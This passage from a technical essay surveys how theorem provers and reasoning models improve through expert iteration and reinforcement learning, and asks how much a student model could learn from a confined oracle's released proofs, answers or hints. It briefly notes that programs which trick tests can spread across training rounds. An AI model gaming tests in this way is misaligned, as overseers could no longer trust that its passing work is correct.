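AlphaProof can also run the loop on a single hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and trains on them before returning to the original. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of the past Olympiad problems using 12 TPU-hours of ordinary search per problem, and 58.3% using 500 TPU-days of training on variants per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it used this training method to solve three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each.

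### What each round adds

Several groups have since published provers and described how they trained them. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company ByteDance. *OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover from the open research community M-A-P. In *OptProver* (2026), Li, Nie and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 and continued the loop in a new field, mathematical optimization, with a new test called OptBench.

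The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

| Prover | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover 7B, version 1 to version 2 | miniF2F, many attempts | 73.0 | 82.4 |
| OProver 8B, three rounds | miniF2F, pass@32 | 79.5 | 91.8 |
| OProver 32B, two rounds | miniF2F, pass@32 | 84.7 | 93.3 |
| OptProver 7B, two rounds | OptBench, pass@1 | 13.25 | 28.75 |
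| OptProver 7B, two rounds | OptBench, pass@32 | 32.0 | 50.0 |

These gains are substantial, but other changes account for some of them. BFS-Prover-V2's best published score on miniF2F, 95.1%, came from a larger model working with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which broke each theorem into simpler ones. The larger model scored 86.1% alone. OProver looks up similar proofs while it works, and each round adds new proofs to its library, so some of its improvement may come from the bigger library rather than the model.

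General-purpose models translated most of BFS-Prover-V2's roughly 3 million problems into Lean, and each round of its loop runs about 10 million tree searches. Xin and colleagues found that training on every successful step soon stopped helping, so they discarded the steps to which the model gave the highest and lowest probabilities. The most probable steps taught the model nothing new, and the least probable were usually clumsy, such as a powerful command with many unnecessary arguments where a simple one would do.

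The prover still stopped improving after a number of rounds, because it had settled into certain kinds of proof and rarely tried others. To fix this, the team had it solve all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs, and trained a fresh copy of the original language model on a strict selection of the new proofs. The new prover scored lower at first, then overtook the old one when it re-entered the loop. BFS-Prover-V2 can find very short proofs, such as a one-line proof of a competition problem for which another leading prover had written more than 2,000 lines.

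OProver's loop also uses failed attempts. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again. If a later attempt works, the failed proof, the errors and the corrected proof together form a training example. Problems that the model solves only some of the time are used for reinforcement learning.

The resulting corpus, OProofs, contains 1.77 million statements, 6.86 million checked proofs and 280,000 examples of repairs. About 76% of the statements are at high-school level or below, and under 5% are at graduate level. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% on miniF2F before the first round, then 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% after the three successive rounds. The second gain was about two problems, so these scores are weak evidence of whether progress was slowing down.

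The slowdown is clearer in OptProver. The first round produced by far the largest gain, and later ones added less and less. Li, Nie and colleagues explain that the early rounds solve the easy and moderately hard problems. The remaining problems have longer proofs, which leave little room for error.

OptProver also often wasted its search on steps that Lean accepted but that led nowhere. One example concerns positive numbers *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ and the inequality

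$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0$.

A prover may split off the sum of the *v*ᵢ, which is easy to prove positive. The step is valid, but the rest of the expression can be negative, so the proof can no longer succeed. The team added a second kind of training that favoured steps on successful branches over the alternatives, and pass@32 rose from 50% to 55.25%. This training relied on information from the search, because a checker can only establish that a step is valid.

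A single round of training on verified answers can help if the problems are close to the ones that matter. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built a test from theorems about machine learning, using a tool that turns individual steps of existing proofs into separate small problems. The same tool extracted 92,815 problems from five other Lean projects, and 88,174 of them were used for training. Two existing provers made eight attempts at each problem and then trained on the correct attempts. The paper reports a gain in pass@1 of about 20%, from starting scores of 16.9% and 20.2%. The training problems had the same format as the test, so some of the improvement probably came from practice with that format.

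### Programs instead of proofs

The same loop can train a model to write code. The problems are programming tasks, and line 6 keeps the programs that pass their tests or are proved correct by a verifier. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning experiment, described earlier, amounts to one pass through the loop with another company's model in place of the search.

Discarding the failed programs did not help NVIDIA's student model, but this does not show that a training loop would work without tests. The teacher was a strong model, so even its failed programs contained plenty of good code. When a model repeatedly trains on its own output, errors have more rounds in which to build up, and a trick that gets past the tests in one round becomes more common in the next.

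Formal verification closes such gaps, at least relative to the specification, but it yields much less training data. Based on Amrollahi and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 4.6, a loop that accepted programs that passed tests would have examples from five times as many tasks as one that required proofs, though the ratio is probably lower with newer models.

### Replacing the search with an oracle

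Suppose now that a confined oracle's operator releases its checked proofs, and the owner of some other model collects them. The loop becomes:

```
1  student ← a language model that can write some Lean
2  repeat:
3      answers ← collect the oracle's newly released proofs
4      keep the answers that the checker accepts
5      student ← train(student, the kept answers)
```

Checking and training are the same as before. Line 3 replaces lines 3 to 5 of the original loop, so the student's owner no longer chooses the problems or searches for solutions.

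Taking proofs from an oracle saves a lot of money, because expert iteration spends most of its running time searching for them. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of an accepted proof is *c*/*p*. At ten cents an attempt and one success in a thousand, that is $100 per proof. The oracle's operator pays for the failed attempts, so the student's owner pays only to check the successful proofs and train on them. Hubert and colleagues wrote that training on AlphaProof's scale was probably beyond most academic groups. With an oracle's proofs, such a group would need much less computing power.

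The saving depends on how many proofs the oracle's operator releases. OProofs contains millions of proofs, while OpenAI's August announcement covered ten problems. The extraction tool from *FormalML* could turn the many steps of a long proof into separate problems. Many of these would be easy enough for the student to attempt itself, so the oracle would supply exercises as well as answers. Even so, a few dozen proofs a year would not come close to replacing the search in BFS-Prover-V2's loop, though a steady stream of verified lemmas and programs might.

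Proofs from outside the loop can also make a student worse. Li, Nie and colleagues had language models translate two textbooks into Lean, producing about 43,000 proof steps, all accepted by Lean. When they trained BFS-Prover-V2 directly on these steps, its OptBench score fell below its starting level. Leaving out the proofs that were least predictable to the model reduced the damage but did not prevent it. They blame the unfamiliar style of the proofs. The model learned to suggest steps that were valid in that style but didn't help with the problem, and these crowded out better suggestions in the search.

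An oracle's proofs could be at least as unfamiliar to the student. The filter that helped BFS-Prover-V2 would be a poor remedy, because it removes the steps a student finds most surprising, and those may include the oracle's best ideas. OptProver got better results when it found its own proofs of known theorems and was trained on those. This also works with an oracle's theorems, but only those the student can prove, and the student's owner must repeat the search. The textbook result comes from one small model that had already trained heavily on its own proofs, so a less specialized student might adapt more easily. OProver did well after initial training on a corpus that included proofs from other open-source provers.

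The oracle version also loses the feedback that makes expert iteration a loop. In expert iteration, training the student improves the search, which then solves harder problems. Here the oracle stays the same however much the student improves. Anthony, Tian and Barber note that if the expert never improves, their algorithm reduces to DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner has reached by itself. An outsider who only collects published proofs isn't even doing DAgger, because nobody asks the oracle about the situations where the student goes wrong. Training on those proofs is ordinary distillation from a fixed set of answers, even if it is repeated whenever new proofs come out. If outsiders could send the oracle their own questions, they could ask about the proof states where their student gets stuck, which would be much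 closer to DAgger.

The student's owner can still start a separate loop afterwards. Ma and colleagues similarly trained OProver first on a corpus that included other provers' work, then had it produce proofs of its own. If an oracle's proofs made a student even slightly better at choosing steps, its first searches would succeed more often and yield more training data. An outsider might gain more from this head start than from imitating the oracle's proofs. But the outsider would have to pay for those searches, and the gains would presumably shrink with each round, as OptProver's did.

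If the oracle's developer trains a student on the answers and then builds the next oracle from that student, the arrangement becomes expert iteration again, because improving the student now improves the expert. Each round might take as long as developing a new model, so the loop would run much more slowly than in a prover such as BFS-Prover-V2. Gwern described such an arrangement when writing about o1 and its successor. It can also arise without anyone planning it. The main Metamath library accepted some of GPT-f's proofs, so any later prover trained on that library learns partly from GPT-f, whoever builds it.

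## What a stronger source adds on problems the student cannot solve

The objection holds only if a confined oracle can solve problems that other models cannot, and those solutions make a student more able. For a language model, "cannot" nearly always means "almost never". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a model gives every possible text some probability, including the correct solution to any problem, but that probability may be so small that no developer could run enough attempts to find it. The less probable the solution is, the more attempts a stronger source saves.

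### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Expert iteration learns nothing from a problem that its search never solves, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has much the same difficulty. Many current methods are variants of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. The model makes a group of attempts, the checker gives attempt *i* a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the method computes the attempt's advantage,

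$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$,

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare success. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The rewards from such a group don't change the model, however much computation the attempts used.

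If a single attempt succeeds one time in a million, the chance that 16 attempts include a success is

$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{16} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-5}$,

or about 1.6 in 100,000. On average, the developer needs a million attempts to see one success. At ten cents an attempt, as in the earlier example, that is $100,000 for one solution. If the chance were one in a billion, the cost would be $100 million. A developer who can copy the solution from an oracle avoids that expense.

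Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common in training sets. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved fewer than half of the approximately 17,000 problems in a popular mathematics set, with 32 attempts at each.

Repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, though. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems still raised the share it could solve within 16 attempts from 7% to 33%. Training can reinforce a correct solution once the model finds one by chance.

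A model can also learn from failures if the training method doesn't subtract the group mean. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave every failed attempt a fixed penalty and trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, this raised the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. But a penalty only makes wrong approaches less likely. If one wrong approach accounts for half of all attempts and training eliminates it, a success rate of one in a million rises to about two in a million.

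Partial credit can do much more. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, devised a new programming syntax for an old puzzle game so that no model could have seen programs in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward also failed. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps the model almost never succeeded, but then it suddenly learned to solve the puzzles and went on to solve every one in the held-out set, without any outside solution. Programs suit this method because they come with many tests, whereas a finished proof only passes or fails.

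### A solution to imitate

The most direct use of a verified solution is as a demonstration. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that puts the demonstration in the same group as the student's own attempts. The student makes seven attempts at each problem, and a verified reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 serves as the eighth. If the student fails all seven times, the mean reward is 1/8 instead of 0. LUFFY does not divide by $\sigma_r$, so the demonstration has an advantage of +7/8 and each failure has −1/8. The student therefore learns to imitate the demonstration. As the student starts to succeed on its own, the mean rises and the demonstration has less influence.

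A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 45,000 mathematics problems in several ways. The table gives its average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation of the traces | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
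| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, imitation alone did slightly worse than reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, and it did much worse elsewhere. LUFFY did better than either, though only barely on the general benchmarks. The demonstrations helped most when the student was weak. On a set of hard problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on its own attempts ended up with no reward, but its reward rose steadily when each group of attempts included a demonstration.

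Yan and colleagues also found that the student tended to learn only the parts of a demonstration to which it already assigned high probability. They corrected this by giving the least likely tokens up to ten times their normal weight. BFS-Prover-V2's filter did the opposite, discarding the most surprising steps.

LUFFY's demonstrations were full reasoning traces. Imitation worked much worse when Qu and colleagues used finished, human-written solutions to their 256 hard problems. The student trained to imitate these solved 2% of the same problems on the first try, compared with 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score on the AIME 2025 exam fell from 48% to 34%. Qu and colleagues blame the style of the solutions, which differs greatly from how the model reasons. OptProver's developers had a similar experience with textbook proofs.

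### A solution as a hint

A solution that makes a poor demonstration can still make a good hint. The developer gives the student the beginning of the solution and rewards it for finishing the problem correctly, whether or not it imitates the solution's style.

Formal proofs are well suited to this. If the hint for the theorem `chain` is `intro p`, the student has `p : P` and must prove R. It earns the reward by writing `exact g (f p)`. The benefit is greater for long proofs. The student in the earlier example, which chooses a correct step 70% of the time, completes a 30-step proof about once in 44,000 attempts. If the developer supplies the first 20 steps, the student completes the other ten about once in 35 attempts, so more than a third of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. As the student improves, the developer can shorten the hint.

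Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this saving in *QuestA*. If a solution has two parts and the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each, it needs about a million attempts to find both in the same attempt. Given the first part as a hint, it needs about a thousand.

One experiment used hints to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on thousands of hard mathematics problems. Each hint initially contained half of DeepSeek-R1's written solution, and later only a quarter. For example, one problem defines a function *f* on the whole numbers and asks for every possible value of *f*(1000). The hint reveals that applying *f* twice gives back the original number and that *f* leaves odd numbers unchanged. After this training, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 49.5% to 62.3%, with no hints in the exam. On the 2024 and 2025 exams together, the number of problems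 it couldn't solve in 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5. Training on hard problems without hints also helped, but much more slowly.

These hints came from R1's final write-up and excluded its reasoning trace. This makes the experiment especially relevant to a confined oracle, because its operator might also release only the final write-up.

Qu and colleagues used human-written solutions as hints. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of the solution from which the student had succeeded at least once, and they trained the student on the problem both with and without this hint. When tested without hints, the student solved 42.5% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference was much larger when they added 1,000 easy problems to the training set. A student trained without hints improved on the easy problems at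 the expense of the hard ones, and solved only 2% of the hard ones at the first try, compared with 14% for a student trained with hints.

Hints help the student even after the developer removes them. The researchers explain that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a student finishing a hinted solution also practises the part the hint covered. When the researchers told the student not to revisit the hint, it did better on hinted problems but worse on unhinted ones, as this explanation predicts. They warn that hints may not be enough if the student lacks the knowledge to understand them.

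### How few solutions may be enough

Even if an oracle's operator released only a few dozen solutions, they could be very useful. Cai and colleagues got large gains from a similar number. They gave a student 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then chose 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, had a stronger model write reasoning traces for them, and briefly trained the student to imitate the traces. After that they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they repeated the whole process three times.

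Across five students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With plain reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. Counting each student's failures separately, the students originally failed on 538 problems. They could solve 226 of these after training, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

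The teacher may not account for all of these gains, because the method also changed the choice of training problems, and Chen and colleagues improved the same kind of score by changing that choice alone. The untrained models also did strangely badly. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first try, whereas *QuestA* lists it at 76%. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required format or length.

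A smaller experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) shows how a few examples could matter so much. It used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the answer to the previous one. A model that had seen two-part chains in supervised fine-tuning then learned to solve longer chains through reinforcement learning. A model that had seen only the individual problems didn't improve at all, even though it had every skill it needed. If this is typical, an oracle's solution could be most useful for showing how to combine familiar steps. According to the paper, however, other researchers found that reinforcement learning could teach such combinations by itself.

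### A solution as an answer key

Answer matching needs a reference answer, so developers can't use it on a problem whose answer nobody knows. An oracle could supply the answer with a proof that it is right, and any developer could then mark a student's attempts against that answer.

This would take very little information. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each contains about 10 bits, yet a developer can use one to mark any number of attempts. An operator who withholds the oracle's proofs and releases only numerical answers would still supply training material. A true-or-false answer is much less useful, because a student that guesses is right half the time.

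An answer key doesn't help with problems the student never solves, since every attempt still gets a reward of zero. It is most useful for problems that the student solves occasionally but nobody has been able to mark. It also adds little in formal proof, where Lean can check an attempt without knowing the answer in advance. None of the experiments described here used answers that were new to people, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

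### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

The value of an outside solution depends partly on what a developer could achieve without it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, for a large *k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, so a large *k* reveals abilities that the model rarely shows.

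A made-up example with two problems shows how a model can get better at its first try and worse over many tries.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school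 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They concluded that a base model's abilities set the limit for current reinforcement learning.

The best-known counterexample was ProRL, a long training run at NVIDIA whose developers reported in 2025 that it had gone beyond its base model on some puzzles. Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, later checked it question by question, often allowing thousands of attempts. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the base model could. It made real gains on a few kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring a graph. On other tasks, ProRL did much better on the first try, but the base model caught up with more attempts.

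Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. The training can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which makes rarer ones disappear. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised first-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but losses on other problems hid these gains in the average.

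The latest results are also mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That fits most of the problems, but a rise in pass@256 does not show that training added nothing.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reconciles many of these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added ability only when the base model had seen little of the task and the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes something close to this as the current consensus. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training on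 solvable problems produces such gains by making individual steps more reliable, until the model can complete long chains of them. If so, making old skills more reliable can produce a new ability, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

If reinforcement learning can't give a model abilities its base model lacks, a developer who wants those abilities needs a better base model or somebody else's solutions. An oracle's answers would then be hard to replace, and the objection would be strong. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, the answers only save the developer time and money. The strongest models of 2026 are some evidence for the second view, since they solved famous open problems with no stronger model to learn from. But they also had better base models and far more computing power than the models in these experiments, most of which had 14 billion parameters or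 fewer.

On the "edge of competence" view, an oracle's most valuable answers are to problems slightly too hard for the student. Proving a famous conjecture may be much too hard, but the lemmas in the proof may be closer to the student's level, and a developer can use hints to bring some of the harder parts within reach.

### Learning from a teacher or learning alone

Several groups have compared a student that learned from a stronger model with one that learned from its own attempts. The table gives scores in percent.

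| Student and test | Own reinforcement learning | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024, 64 attempts | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva, 1 attempt | 40.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva, 256 attempts | 55.2 | 66.9 |

The first row comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1. One copy of the student was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, while the other learned to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning traces. The copy that imitated the examples did much better, but the comparison leaves out the cost of making R1.

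In the Qwen3 report of May 2025, a student model that had already learned to imitate a teacher scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. The Qwen team then tried two ways to improve it further. One was reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 GPU-hours. In the other, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This second method took about 1,800 GPU-hours and worked better. It also raised the student's score with 64 attempts per problem, which had been 90.0%, while reinforcement learning did not. A confined oracle's operator would presumably never allow the second method, because it requires access to the oracle's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

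The last two rows are from Wu and colleagues, who used the same base model and the same 103,000 problems for both methods. Reinforcement learning scored higher on the first attempt, but imitating worked solutions scored much higher when the students had 256 attempts. Across six benchmarks, imitation never reduced the number of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. A teacher therefore seems to widen the range of problems a student can solve, while the student's own practice makes it more reliable within that range. LUFFY's results suggest that combining the two works best.

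The teachers in these comparisons provided full reasoning, and sometimes much more, so the gains probably overstate what an outsider could get from an oracle's bare proofs. The hint experiments are a closer guide to that benefit. In Qu and colleagues' test with 1,000 easy problems in the training mix, hints from finished solutions helped a lot on the hard training problems but barely changed the AIME 2025 score, which was about 62% with or without them. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, first-try accuracy rose from 37.0% to 40.5%, and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 60% to 70%.

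## How much an answer teaches without the reasoning behind it

If the operator withholds a confined oracle's reasoning traces, how much a student model can learn depends on what the operator releases instead. The student can learn far more from a formal proof than from a yes or no.

### One problem, seven possible outputs

Suppose you colour each whole number from 1 to *n* red or blue so that *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* never all have the same colour, even when *a* and *b* are equal. For example, 1 and 2 need different colours, because 1 + 1 = 2. What is the largest *n* for which this is possible?

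The answer is 4. The table lists what an oracle could release about this problem, roughly in order of how much a student could learn from it.

| Output | In this problem | What it offers a student |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is *n* = 5 possible?" No | One bit, which a guess gets right half the time |
| Number | 4 | An answer to aim for |
| Certificate | 1 and 4 red, 2 and 3 blue | A valid example, but no way of finding one |
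| Working code | A program that searches for colourings | A method that also solves similar problems |
| Formal proof | Five steps in Lean | Every step of the argument that 5 is impossible |
| Written explanation | The argument in words | The idea behind the steps |
| Full reasoning trace | The argument and the attempts before it | Practice in searching and recovering from mistakes |

The certificate is a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that meets all the conditions. It is easy to guess here because two of the 16 possible colourings work. Certificates are more valuable when the search is harder. With three colours, the largest *n* is 13, which has about 1.6 million possible colourings. Even then, a valid colouring of 1 to 13 doesn't show that 14 is impossible.

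This Python program finds the answer by colouring the numbers in order and going back when it gets stuck:

```
def longest(c):              # c holds the colours of 1, 2, ..., len(c)
    n, best = len(c) + 1, len(c)
    for colour in "RB":
        if all(not (c[a-1] == c[n-a-1] == colour) for a in range(1, n)):
            best = max(best, longest(c + colour))
    return best
```

`longest("")` returns 4, and changing `"RB"` to `"RBG"` makes it return 13, so a student that imitates the program also learns something about the three-colour problem, but not why 5 is impossible with two colours.

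A formal proof contains that argument. The colours are interchangeable, so we can assume 1 is red. `R3` below means 3 is red, and the digits in each assumption's name give the sum it comes from.

```
theorem no_five (R1 R2 R3 R4 R5 : Prop) (r1 : R1)
    (h112 : ¬(R1 ∧ R2))
    (h224 : R2 ∨ R4)
    (h134 : ¬(R1 ∧ R3 ∧ R4))
    (h145 : ¬(R1 ∧ R4 ∧ R5))
    (h235 : R2 ∨ R3 ∨ R5) : False := by
  have n2 : ¬R2 := fun r2 => h112 ⟨r1, r2⟩
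  have r4 : R4 := h224.resolve_left n2
  have n3 : ¬R3 := fun r3 => h134 ⟨r1, r3, r4⟩
  have n5 : ¬R5 := fun r5 => h145 ⟨r1, r4, r5⟩
  exact h235.elim n2 (fun h => h.elim n3 n5)
```

In words, if 1 is red then 2 must be blue, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. That leaves no colour for 5, since 1 + 4 = 5 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue. A written explanation might add that the idea is to look for a number whose colour the earlier choices force.

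A full trace would also include the mistakes. The solver might first colour the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue, notice that 2 + 2 = 4 breaks the rule, and then look for forced choices. A student could learn from this what to do when a first idea fails.

The order in the table is only approximate, since a proof can teach very little. If the theorem uses true-or-false values instead of propositions, the proof can be the single word `decide`, which makes Lean test all 32 colourings. The five-colour version, which the computer scientist Marijn Heule settled in 2017, is a more extreme case. His machine-checked proof takes up about two petabytes, but most of it is a record of a case search, and a student would probably learn more from a page of good explanation.

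A simple program can check a colouring or a Lean proof, but not whether an explanation is sound or a reasoning trace is an honest record. A strict version of the scheme would therefore exclude explanations and traces, which usually teach the most, and the objection would have to rest mainly on code and formal proofs.

### What theory says about seeing the steps

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, compare learning from answers alone with learning from the steps that lead to them. They treat a language model as a function *f* that takes a string and returns the next token. The model starts with a question and applies *f* repeatedly, adding each new token to the end of the string before applying *f* again. After *T* applications, this gives a chain of *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer.

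The learner knows only that *f* belongs to some class of functions *F*. Depending on the setting, each training example pairs a question with either its full chain or only the final token. In both settings, the learner is tested on predicting the final token for new questions.

The learner needs enough examples to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it gets at most a fraction ε of new questions wrong. How many it needs depends on the VC dimension of *F*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number *d* for which some set of *d* inputs can receive every possible combination of yes-or-no outputs from functions in *F*. Suppose *d* is finite and each token is 0 or 1.

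When the learner sees only answers, the bound that Joshi and colleagues proved means that the number of examples it needs is at most of order

$\frac{dT + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$.

This grows in proportion to *T*, and they found classes for which such growth is unavoidable. When the learner sees full chains, they showed that the number grows at most with the logarithm of *T*. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then proved that it need not grow with *T* at all. A learner that sees full chains needs at most

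$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$

examples, where *c* depends on *F* but not on *T*. In the worst case, then, hiding a chain of 1,000 steps can multiply the number of examples a learner needs by something like a thousand. It doesn't always do so. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that, with answers only, essentially any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class.

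A puzzle with 1,000 switches shows where such a difference can come from. Somebody secretly chooses a subset of the switches. Each example lists which switches are on, and its answer is whether an odd number of the chosen switches are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets and each answer gives one bit, so a learner needs at least 1,000 examples to identify the subset for certain. If each example also shows the running result, odd or even, after every switch, the learner can tell whether each switch that is on belongs to the subset, because the result changes only if it does. With random settings, each example settles about half of the remaining switches, and 20 examples settle all 1,000 with a probability of about 99.9%.

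Training on intermediate steps can also save computing time. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) starts from the well-known result that no algorithm can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. It shows that when training includes intermediate steps, even simple linear predictors can learn to carry out practically any computation, one token at a time. Its main example is parity, a version of the switch puzzle.

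These results apply only loosely to a confined oracle, because they assume that the teacher follows one fixed rule from a class known to the learner and that each question has one correct output. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a theorem may have several valid proofs, which calls for a more general definition of error. The worst case also assumes a learner that starts from nothing, whereas a modern language model has already learned a great deal about reasoning and may need only a few answers to learn what it should do. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that even learning from full chains of reasoning is at least as hard as learning to predict a single token.

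### A formal proof shows the steps but not the search

Hanneke and colleagues introduce their work by comparing two ways to learn mathematics from a master. One student sees only the theorems and polished proofs, while another also sees the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches. Here a proof counts as an end product, even though it consists of steps.

A Lean proof is partly an answer and partly the reasoning behind it. A student learning to write Lean gets something close to a full chain of reasoning, because each line of `no_five` provides a proof state and a correct next step, the kind of example that expert iteration uses. But the proof omits most of the work of finding it, which a student learning to discover proofs would need to see.

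Suppose a solver has coloured 1 red and 2 blue, and now tries red for 3. Then 4 can't be red, because 1 + 3 = 4, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 2 = 4, so the solver has to go back. This dead end doesn't appear in the finished proof, which works out the colour of 4 before that of 3. A student trained on thousands of such proofs would see a good move in every position but never how a solver notices a bad one. OProver addressed this by including repaired failures, which an oracle's operator need not release.

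A proof also leaves out the reasons for its choices. They are easy to guess in `no_five`, but in a long proof a reader may check every line of an odd-looking lemma and still have no idea how anyone thought of it. Knowing how someone found the lemma may be what a student most needs to solve the next problem.

The text of a formal proof may not show every logical step. In Lean, a single command such as `decide` can stand in for many steps, all of which the kernel checks. Software can expand these commands, but the result is often long and hard to read.

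### Do shortened proofs teach less?

An operator might try to make proofs less useful for training by removing everything inessential. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025), which shortened proofs for a different reason. Developers usually reward a prover only for correctness, so its proofs can become very bloated. One system's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the informal version.

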